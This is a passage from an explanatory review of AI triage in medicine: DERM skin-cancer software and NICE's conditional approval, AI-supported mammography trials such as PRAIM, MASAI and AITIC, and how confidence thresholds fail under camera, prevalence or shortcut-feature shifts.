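DERM assesses skin lesions after a GP has made an urgent referral for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. The software then assigns the lesion to one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two kinds of pre-cancer, atypical mole or benign. A patient with a benign result can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

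Fixed rules exclude some cases before the score is used, as they do for ChestLink. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) list their hospital's exclusions in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. These exclusions include patients under 18 or with four or more lesions, and lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, according to company data in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and devices to use.

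If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM labels it as the most severe of them, not the most probable. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, which the software might label a melanoma. A rule based on confidence in the most probable class would have closed that case as benign.

The sensitivity target is 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for pre-cancers and basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads. A developer can turn such a target into a threshold by lowering the score needed for a "melanoma" label until at least 95% of known melanomas receive it, which still allows up to one in 20 to be missed. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* says the company bases its targets on the best clinical performance in published research and agrees them with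 a committee of dermatologists and health economists. Hospitals can also ask for different settings, according to Earnshaw and colleagues.

### NICE's conditional approval

In May 2025, NICE recommended using DERM for three years on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence. In its draft guidance, NICE had asked for more research first, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE updated the evidence plan in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

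Two of the studies NICE considered compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Comparison | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists reading photographs (DERM-005) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients (DERM-003) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE found no evidence in these studies that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but that doesn't show it is as sensitive. Neither study tested for equivalence, and the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity in the first comparison runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, so DERM could have been much worse than the dermatologists without the study detecting it. The second comparison also shows that a dermatologist who sees the patient can reassure far more healthy people than DERM can.

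A hospital can have a dermatologist check each lesion that DERM would discharge. NICE's assessors estimated that this "second read" raises sensitivity from about 95% to 98%, but it takes up much of the time DERM saves. At two hospitals, second readers overturned 40–50% of DERM's discharges, and an evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group in south-east England, found a rate of 36%.

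About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, and NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases. By a rough calculation, for every 1,000 referrals, second readers would check 300 discharges and overturn about 120 of them to find roughly two cancers that DERM would have missed, out of 60 in total. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a hospital weighs a missed cancer against an extra appointment. Most missed cancers are likely to be less dangerous than melanoma.

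NICE requires a clinician's review for patients with black or brown skin. The company's data showed no missed cancers in this group, but the numbers were small. In DERM-005, 1% of participants had black skin, and in DERM-003 none did. For other patients, NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with second reads and to move to autonomous use once staff are confident in how the service runs.

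NICE also doubted that DERM would save as much work as it appears to. Where dermatologists already assess photographs, they can discharge many patients without an appointment. Some people with harmless lesions still need treatment for a skin condition, so discharging them from the urgent pathway may only move them to a slower queue.

### DERM's latest results

The company's newest figures cover December 2023 to November 2025. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports on 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a final diagnosis. Dermatologists gave every lesion a second read, including those DERM had labelled benign.

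| Cancer | Cases | Target | Sensitivity | Missed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 95% | 96.9% | 59 |
| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 95% | 98.1% | 20 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 95% | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 90% | 97.9% | 114 |

The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma, so about 1 in 200 lesions that DERM classified as benign was a cancer and about 1 in 1,000 was a melanoma. The melanoma figure is high partly because melanoma was rare. Only 2% of the lesions with a final diagnosis were melanomas, so clearing lesions at random would have given a negative predictive value of 98%.

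DERM correctly identified as benign 87.1% of the harmless lesions that dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of those that needed a biopsy to confirm they were benign. Like ChestLink, it mostly closes cases that a specialist would find easy. All six researchers work for Skin Analytics. More than a fifth of the lesions had no final diagnosis, which would bias the results if those lesions differed from the rest. The company's researchers had faced the same criticism over an earlier evaluation. In their *Response*, they accepted it in part but argued that it did not substantially undermine their results.

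That earlier evaluation, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, also reported that no patient discharged by DERM had come back with cancer in the same lesion. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because patients with slow-growing cancers may not return for years, and some patients may go elsewhere.

Earnshaw and colleagues, from the NHS and the University of Manchester, studied DERM's first three months at a hospital in Salford, where it assessed 1,230 lesions. Dermatologists reviewed 519 remotely, 208 of them because the image was unsuitable for the software. Of the other 311, for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, they discharged 231 and called in 80. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

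If all 311 were lesions that DERM would have discharged, the miss rate among them was 1.3%, more than twice the company's 0.5%. But that rate is based on only four cases, and its 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.3% includes the company's figure, so the two results are compatible. The Salford figure may also be too low, because the 231 discharged patients had no biopsy.

DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as a common pre-cancer. The patients saw a dermatologist because Salford sends pre-cancers to the clinic. At a hospital that gave pre-cancers low priority, they might have waited much longer. Earnshaw and colleagues think it may be too early to remove human review.

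The NHS is nevertheless expanding autonomous use. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital reports, in *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access*, that discharging benign lesions without a dermatologist's check has freed more than 35% of dermatologist appointments for urgent cases. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would begin using DERM that autumn (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Another 25 trusts in England already had it. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, although its press release also gives a figure of up to 40%.

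Patients may be less keen on having lesions closed without a clinician. *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (University of Bristol, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group. People also preferred tools that a clinician uses in a GP surgery, so that they could still talk to someone about the lesion.

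### Coverage and misses compared

With cleared cases as the denominator, the main studies look like this:

| System and place | Cases | Cleared, or would have been | Serious misses | Share of cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray software, Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 1 | 0.8% |
| ChestLink, Oulu | 9,579 | 1,701 (18%) | 9 | 0.5% |
| ChestLink, Birmingham | 82,761 | About 10,200 (12%) | 15 | 0.15% |
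| Annalise, five NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 | 0.25% |
| DERM, Salford | 1,230 | 311 (25%) | 4 | 1.3% |

The table can't be used to rank the products because the misses differ in severity. The Danish study counted critical findings, while the nine misses in Oulu were only potentially significant, and the researchers there considered them almost harmless. Every DERM miss was a cancer. DERM also assesses people whose GPs already suspect cancer, so it has more chances to miss disease than software that reads routine chest X-rays.

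After a miss, patients can also watch a skin lesion for changes, but not a small tumour in the lung. Those whom DERM discharges are advised to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes.

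## Mammograms cleared or routed by AI risk score

In European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so software can take over much of the reading while a person still reviews every case. In Germany, the two read each woman's four images independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 German women. For every 1,000 women screened, doctors recalled 42, recommended biopsies for 10 and found cancer in 6.

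When two radiologists each read the mammograms of 1,000 women, they make 2,000 readings to find six cancers. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, it takes about 2,300 second readings to find one extra cancer. If software could identify the women at lowest risk, a programme could drop most second readings and miss few additional cancers.

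### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. They are also common. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites 2011–2016 data in which the German programme detected only about 70–72% of cancers, despite double reading.

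Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82, even with hindsight. Some of those 82 tumours may have grown after the screening, and others may not have been visible on a mammogram.

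The interval cancer rate also leaves out some mistakes. If a reader misses a slow-growing tumour, it may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it, and the case then counts as a success. Still, the rate is the best available test of whether a new way of reading misses dangerous cancers. Measuring it requires years of follow-up, and the trial must be very large because fewer than two women in 1,000 have an interval cancer.

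### From an extra check to no reader

The most cautious design adds software to ordinary reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which software flagged the mammograms of 1,345 women (12.4%) for an additional human review. Doctors recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, or about one for every 1,000 women screened.

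Other designs replace one of the two radiologists with software. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, detection was at least as good with this design, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested the same idea on past mammograms from 50,000 British women. Accuracy was again no worse, but when the software and the reader disagreed, the human arbitrators overruled some of the software's correct warnings about women who later had cancer diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

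In the most autonomous approach, software clears normal mammograms and recalls women with suspicious ones, much as CoDoC relies on software for confident results of either kind. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which this approach reduced reading workload by 62.6% and false alarms by 25.1%.

Three large studies lie between these extremes:

| Study | Readers for a low-risk mammogram | Readers for a high-risk mammogram |
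|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Two, who may see a "normal" tag | Two, with a warning if one dismisses it |
| MASAI, Sweden | One | Two, with AI marks |
| AITIC, Spain | None in the AI strategy | Two, with AI support |

### Decision referral and PRAIM

The German design began as a simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which called it "decision referral". The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. It treats scores below a lower cut-off as normal and scores above an upper cut-off as suspicious, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In the main version, the lower cut-off kept 97% of the cancers in a tuning dataset out of the normal group, and the upper cut-off kept 98% of the healthy women out of the suspicious group.

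These are the results for 82,851 mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software deciding every case | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
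| Decision referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

On real mammograms, the software did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but combining its confident decisions with a radiologist's did better than either alone. This is the basic safety argument for confidence-based autonomy.

The data contained only cancers that the German programme had detected, so two readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation could therefore show that the software catches cancers one reader misses and the other finds, but not how it handles cancers that both miss. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study.

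PRAIM tested a version of this design in routine screening at 12 German sites, but radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged 56.7% of them as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the software's "safety net" displayed an alert marking the suspicious area and requesting a second look.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other reader might have caught some of them, because for most women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software.

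The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the software and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual program for the rest because it had better zoom functions and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same program. This switching put more of the suspicious mammograms in the comparison group, which made the software look worse at finding cancer than it was.

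Eisemann and colleagues abandoned their original analysis plan and reweighted the data, so that the two groups matched in the software's predictions and in which radiologists had read the images. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
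| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, screening with AI found an estimated 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. In the raw data, recalls were 16% higher with AI, so the reduction in recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers tested the method on a comparison in which AI should have had no effect. It gave a reassuring difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several per cent could remain.

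### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the two kinds of reading. Its software, Transpara, gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms get each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

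The full results cover 105,915 women and come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

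| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. These results are strong, although 44% fewer readings does not necessarily mean 44% less time spent reading.

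The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggest. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading leads to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. It found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it narrowly met its aim. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also notes that the trial did not show a reduction. The AI-supported group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

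The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never.

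Finding a cancer one screening round earlier can help the patient, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm. This problem, called overdiagnosis, is most a concern for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Radiologists with AI support found 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the additional cancers were high-grade, which are more likely to become dangerous, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

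The trial took place at one reading centre with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. However, an earlier analysis of the trial shows how little those radiologists found among the low scores:

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
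|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If nobody had read the mammograms scored 1 to 7, the programme would have missed six of these 244 cancers and avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings. But the six include only cancers that a single radiologist found after seeing a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that only 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10. A newer version of the software raised the share of screen-detected cancers scored 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but did not raise the share for interval cancers.

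A reader also considers more than the image. In the earlier MASAI analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that clears mammograms automatically would need a separate rule to make sure these women see a doctor.

### AITIC: no reader for low scores

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the AITIC trial, which applied two reading strategies to the images of each of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read all the images without AI, so every woman still had a human reading. In the AI strategy, Transpara classified low-risk images, those scored 1 to 7, as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its support.

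OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations, which reduced readings from 62,602 to 22,768, or by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The trial's limit was a 5% increase, so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test on recalls.

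Because both strategies covered the same women, the 252 cancers can be sorted by who found them:

| | Standard reading found it | Standard reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy found it | 174 | 54 |
| Radiologists with AI support missed it | 13 | Unknown |
| Software cleared it unread | 11 | Unknown |

Because the design is paired, chance differences between groups of women cannot explain the result, and each cancer that only one strategy found can be traced to a particular decision. At least 11 of the 19,917 cleared women had cancer (bottom row), about 1 in 1,800. Those 11 were 4.4% of all the cancers found. With so few cases, the underlying number could plausibly be from about 5 to 20.

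The trial cannot fill in the two unknown cells, because nobody recalled those women for further tests. Follow-up could reveal some of their cancers later, but it could not compare the two strategies' interval cancer rates. When standard reading found a cancer that the software had cleared, doctors treated it, so it could not become an interval cancer. In a programme that used only the AI strategy, those 11 women would have received a normal result. Measuring what happens to such women requires a trial like MASAI, in which each woman gets only one kind of reading.

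The results also differed by type of imaging. About 17,300 women had ordinary digital mammography, and about 14,000 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices. With ordinary mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled an additional 1.3% of them. With tomosynthesis, neither rate changed much, although the number of readings still fell by 65.5%.

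Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The table below compares this with the cancers that people found among low-risk images in the other studies. The AITIC denominators are calculated from the published percentages.

| Low-risk images | Number | Cancers people found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, one reader who saw the score | 30,464 | 6 | 0.20 |
| PRAIM, at least one reader with AI | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 |
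| PRAIM, both readers without AI | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammography | About 10,760 | 2 | 0.19 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | About 9,150 | 9 | 0.98 |

In the studies of ordinary mammography, people consistently found about one cancer in every 5,000 images that the software scored as low-risk. The rate in tomosynthesis was about five times as high. The software may be worse at interpreting tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more on those images and find cancers that everyone would have missed on an ordinary mammogram. The paired design cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not count cancers that both strategies missed.

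The two PRAIM rows suggest another reason to treat the counts as minimums. Readers found fewer cancers among low-risk images when at least one of them used the software. They found 20, but would have found about 36 at the rate of readers without AI. This may be partly chance or a difference between sites, but radiologists may also look less carefully at an image tagged as normal.

### What clearing costs and what AI support adds

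A headline such as "two-thirds less reading and 15% more cancers" combines the effects of clearing some images without a human reading and giving radiologists AI support on the rest. Clearing an image can't help find a cancer in it, so the additional cancers must come from the images that people still read. In AITIC, standard reading found 187 cancers among the images scored 8 to 10, and radiologists with AI support found 228. Support therefore added 41 cancers and clearing lost 11, for a net gain of 30. If radiologists had read everything and also found those 11, the total would have been 239.

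Studies in which AI cleared no mammograms also found more cancers with AI support. In GEMINI, the additional cancers came from an added check. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads each mammogram, cancer detection was 5.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, with no significant change in recalls. A programme with enough radiologists could get this benefit without clearing anything, so the case for clearing rests on the time it saves and the false alarms it prevents.

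PRAIM gives an idea of how many false alarms that might be. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. This counts only the cancers that readers found despite the tag, so the true loss could be somewhat larger.

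The extra recalls in AITIC must likewise have come from the images that radiologists read with AI support, because a cleared image cannot lead to a recall. Radiologists recalled about 1,720 women under the AI strategy, compared with 1,500 under standard reading. The AI strategy found 30 more cancers and caused about 190 more false alarms, or about six for each additional cancer. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. Some of the additional cancers may again be overdiagnosed, since the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

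MASAI used the same version of the software with hardly any increase in false alarms, so using it does not inevitably cause the increase seen in Córdoba. Swedish radiologists also recall far fewer women to begin with, about 2% of those screened. A programme that wanted the Spanish savings without the extra recalls could keep clearing low-risk images but change how readers use the software's marks on the others.

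In AITIC, clearing alone saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 cancers that standard reading found, or about one cancer for every 3,600 readings saved. The rate was about one per 10,800 for ordinary mammography and one per 2,000 for tomosynthesis. A programme that would accept at most one missed cancer for every 5,000 readings saved could therefore justify clearing ordinary mammograms at this threshold, but not tomosynthesis images. The risk may also be higher than average among images scored 7, the highest score that the software clears.

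MASAI cannot yet separate the two effects because it compared the combination of single reading and AI support with ordinary double reading. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers are now running the software on the comparison group's mammograms to compare readers' performance on women with similar scores. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

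A larger trial has just begun recruiting in England (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If the trial had two equal groups and interval cancer rates like those in MASAI, it would be just large enough to distinguish a 12% reduction from no change.

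## When the system is confident and wrong

Diagnostic software hands over cases when its confidence is low, so clinicians can correct its mistakes in those cases but don't review its confident mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. It defers 45 of them to clinicians, who correct four in five, leaving nine errors. The other five patients get a wrong automatic report, so 14 errors remain in total. If ten of the deferred errors became confident ones, the software's accuracy would still be 95%, but 22 errors would remain.

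### New scanners, sites and patients

A confidence score that works with one camera may fail with another. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sorts skin lesions into melanomas, basal cell carcinomas, moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths). The researchers developed it on 11,259 images, mostly from dermoscopes, then tested it without adjustment on 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil.

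Their policy has three levels. It combines the model's confidence, entropy, energy score and conformal set size into one risk score, and two thresholds on that score decide whether to accept the model's answer, send the lesion for specialist review or defer it as unreliable. The figures below are averages over five training runs:

| | Original image collections | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
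| Answer accepted | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Specialist review | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Deferred as unreliable | 20.6% | 41.4% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 2.1% | 7.0% |

The policy accepted about a third as many answers, but the error rate among them more than tripled. A threshold on confidence alone did worse, accepting 7.4% of the photographs while its error rate rose from 1.9% to 14.3%. Shakir and colleagues intend the policy to support specialists. If a system closed the accepted cases without human review, nobody would see these errors, and staff would probably notice only that the software was handing over more work.

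The mix of lesions changed along with the camera. Moles made up 70% of the original images but 18% of the photographs, while basal cell carcinomas rose from 5% to 61%. The model's average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, fell by 19.4 percentage points overall, but by 14.8 when the researchers compared equal numbers of each lesion type. The mix of lesions therefore explains part of the drop, and the rest could come from the cameras, the patients or other differences between the collections.

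Recalibration only partly corrects this kind of shift. Rescaling the scores on the original images reduced calibration error on the photographs from 21.1% to 11.6%, still more than three times the error on the original images. Local photographs with confirmed diagnoses would probably work better, but collecting them takes time and the study deliberately used none. Rescaling also does little to help confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUC for this fell from 0.82 to 0.70 on the photographs. A scope rule that bars smartphone photographs would be simple and safe, but clinics without dermoscopes would get no automation.

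A new site may also record less about its patients. Yu and colleagues took data on 5,000 intensive care patients from a database covering about 200 American hospitals and had to fill in the temperature for 91.7% of them. They used the median temperature from the training data, so a patient with an unrecorded fever appears to have an ordinary temperature. No score calculated from that record can take the fever into account. A rule could defer every patient with a missing temperature, but here it would defer nearly everyone.

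### A change in prevalence

A risk score is also tied to how common the disease was where developers calibrated it. If prevalence changes from *π* to *π*′, and sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [*π*′/(1 − *π*′)] / [*π*/(1 − *π*)],

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*.

Suppose developers calibrated the software in a screening programme where 0.6% of patients have the disease, and a clinic where 3% have it then uses the software. The multiplier is the ratio of the odds of disease in the two settings, 0.0309/0.0060, or about 5.1. A score of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 0.0010, which the multiplier raises to 0.0051. The patient's real risk is about 0.5%, five times the score.

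If the clinic keeps the old threshold, it clears more people with disease. The table assumes 100,000 patients at each site and software that clears 60% of healthy patients and 4% of sick ones:

| | Screening programme (0.6%) | Clinic (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 600 | 3,000 |
| Sick patients cleared | 24 | 120 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 59,640 | 58,200 |
| Sick share of those cleared | 0.04% | 0.21% |
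| Coverage | 59.7% | 58.3% |

Staff get almost no warning of this change, unlike the change of camera. Coverage falls by just over one percentage point, while the number of missed patients rises fivefold. Sensitivity stays at 96%, so a hospital that tracks only sensitivity would see nothing wrong.

To clear only patients whose real risk is below 0.1%, the clinic would have to lower the threshold on the old score to about 0.02%. This correction requires only one local number, the prevalence, but it reduces coverage.

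Vasilev and colleagues report that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, depending on the study. Moving software from the low end of that range to the high end would multiply the odds of disease by about 25, so a patient with a score of 0.1% would have an actual risk of 2.4%.

Confident abnormal results, by contrast, are wrong more often when prevalence is low. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated how the share of abnormal brain scan slices would affect Gemma-4-12B's error rate. When 70% of the slices were abnormal, 17% of its "tumour" answers were wrong. If only 10% were abnormal, 81% would be wrong. The model's published sensitivity and specificity imply that the same change would reduce the error rate of its "no tumour" answers from 56% to about 6%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a confidence threshold set in a cancer clinic will work for patients with headaches.

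The correction fails if the disease itself looks different at the new site. A clinic might see more advanced tumours, which are easier to detect, or patients with a form of the disease that was rare in the original programme. The clinic then needs full recalibration on its own cases, and perhaps a new model.

### Tubes, markers and other incidental features

A model can learn to recognise something that often accompanies a disease instead of the disease itself. Doctors often drain fluid around the lung through a chest tube, so a model trained to find the fluid may partly learn to find tubes. It then does well on average but misses fluid in patients who have no tube. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, point out that these patients matter most because their condition may not have been diagnosed or treated.

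Jones and colleagues studied this problem using 156,848 chest X-rays. Raising the confidence threshold increased the model's average accuracy, but accuracy for the group it handled worst rose slightly and then fell. The absence of a tube can make a model confidently wrong, so a stricter threshold does not reliably remove the error.

A detector for unfamiliar images would help little here, because an X-ray without a tube is ordinary. A scope rule can't single out the patients at risk either, since nobody knows in advance who has fluid. Sending every X-ray without a tube to a radiologist would protect these patients, but would also exclude most of the healthy people whose X-rays a hospital wants to automate.

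Changing the training works better. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases. Jones and colleagues also tried a method that minimises the error in whichever group currently has the highest:

training loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

The X-rays fell into four groups, according to whether the patient had fluid and whether the image showed a tube or other device. The new method made accuracy much more even across the groups, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group too. However, the method requires someone to suspect beforehand that devices matter and to label them in the training images.

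Less obvious features can cause the same problem. *Drop the shortcuts* cites DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that models for detecting COVID-19 may rely on markings in the X-ray, such as the letter that shows the patient's left or right side. The paper's own remedy, altering the training images, made models fairer and less able to detect a patient's race.

Preparing images differently for each group can also introduce incidental features. In Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' data, the patients' brain scans had the skull digitally removed, but the healthy volunteers' scans did not. A model could tell the two groups apart just by whether the skull was present. A model trained on such a mixture might get excellent test results that would not carry over to a hospital.

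### Rare diseases and diseases missing from the list

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well software detects rare diseases. If 5 of 1,000 abnormal test scans show a rare tumour and the software marks all five as normal, its sensitivity falls by only half a percentage point. The software may also be confident in these mistakes, because its training included few or no examples that would have taught it to be less confident.

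Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested how well confidence scores work for rare genetic diseases. They gave language models the recorded findings, such as seizures or short stature, of 2,000 patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. For diseases affecting fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, eight small models each ranked the correct diagnosis first at most 4.6% of the time. For more common diseases in the sample, most of these models did so 33% to 41% of the time.

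At 4.6%, no confidence score can make the answers reliable. Out of 1,000 patients, the model gets 46 right. If the system endorses its answer for 100 patients, at most 46 of those answers can be right, even if the score finds every correct one. In general,

accuracy among endorsed answers ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*),

where *p* is the model's overall accuracy and *c* the share of cases it answers. A hospital that wanted 50% accuracy at 10% coverage would need a better model, because recalibration can't create right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right about 18.6% to 22.4% of these patients, so this limit did not rule it out.

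A program that compared findings with published disease profiles got 25.6% of diagnoses right. When Jiang and colleagues let it endorse only the most confident tenth of its answers, 71% of those were right, so about three in ten were wrong. In most of these errors the program still identified the right gene, but a wrong diagnosis can mislead relatives about their own risk. The program's accuracy is also uncertain because some of the patient records and disease profiles come from the same publications. Under a stricter control for this overlap, its overall accuracy could be as low as 5.2%.

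Local recalibration is unrealistic for ultra-rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 patients with such diseases. Conformal guarantees also failed for diseases absent from the calibration data.

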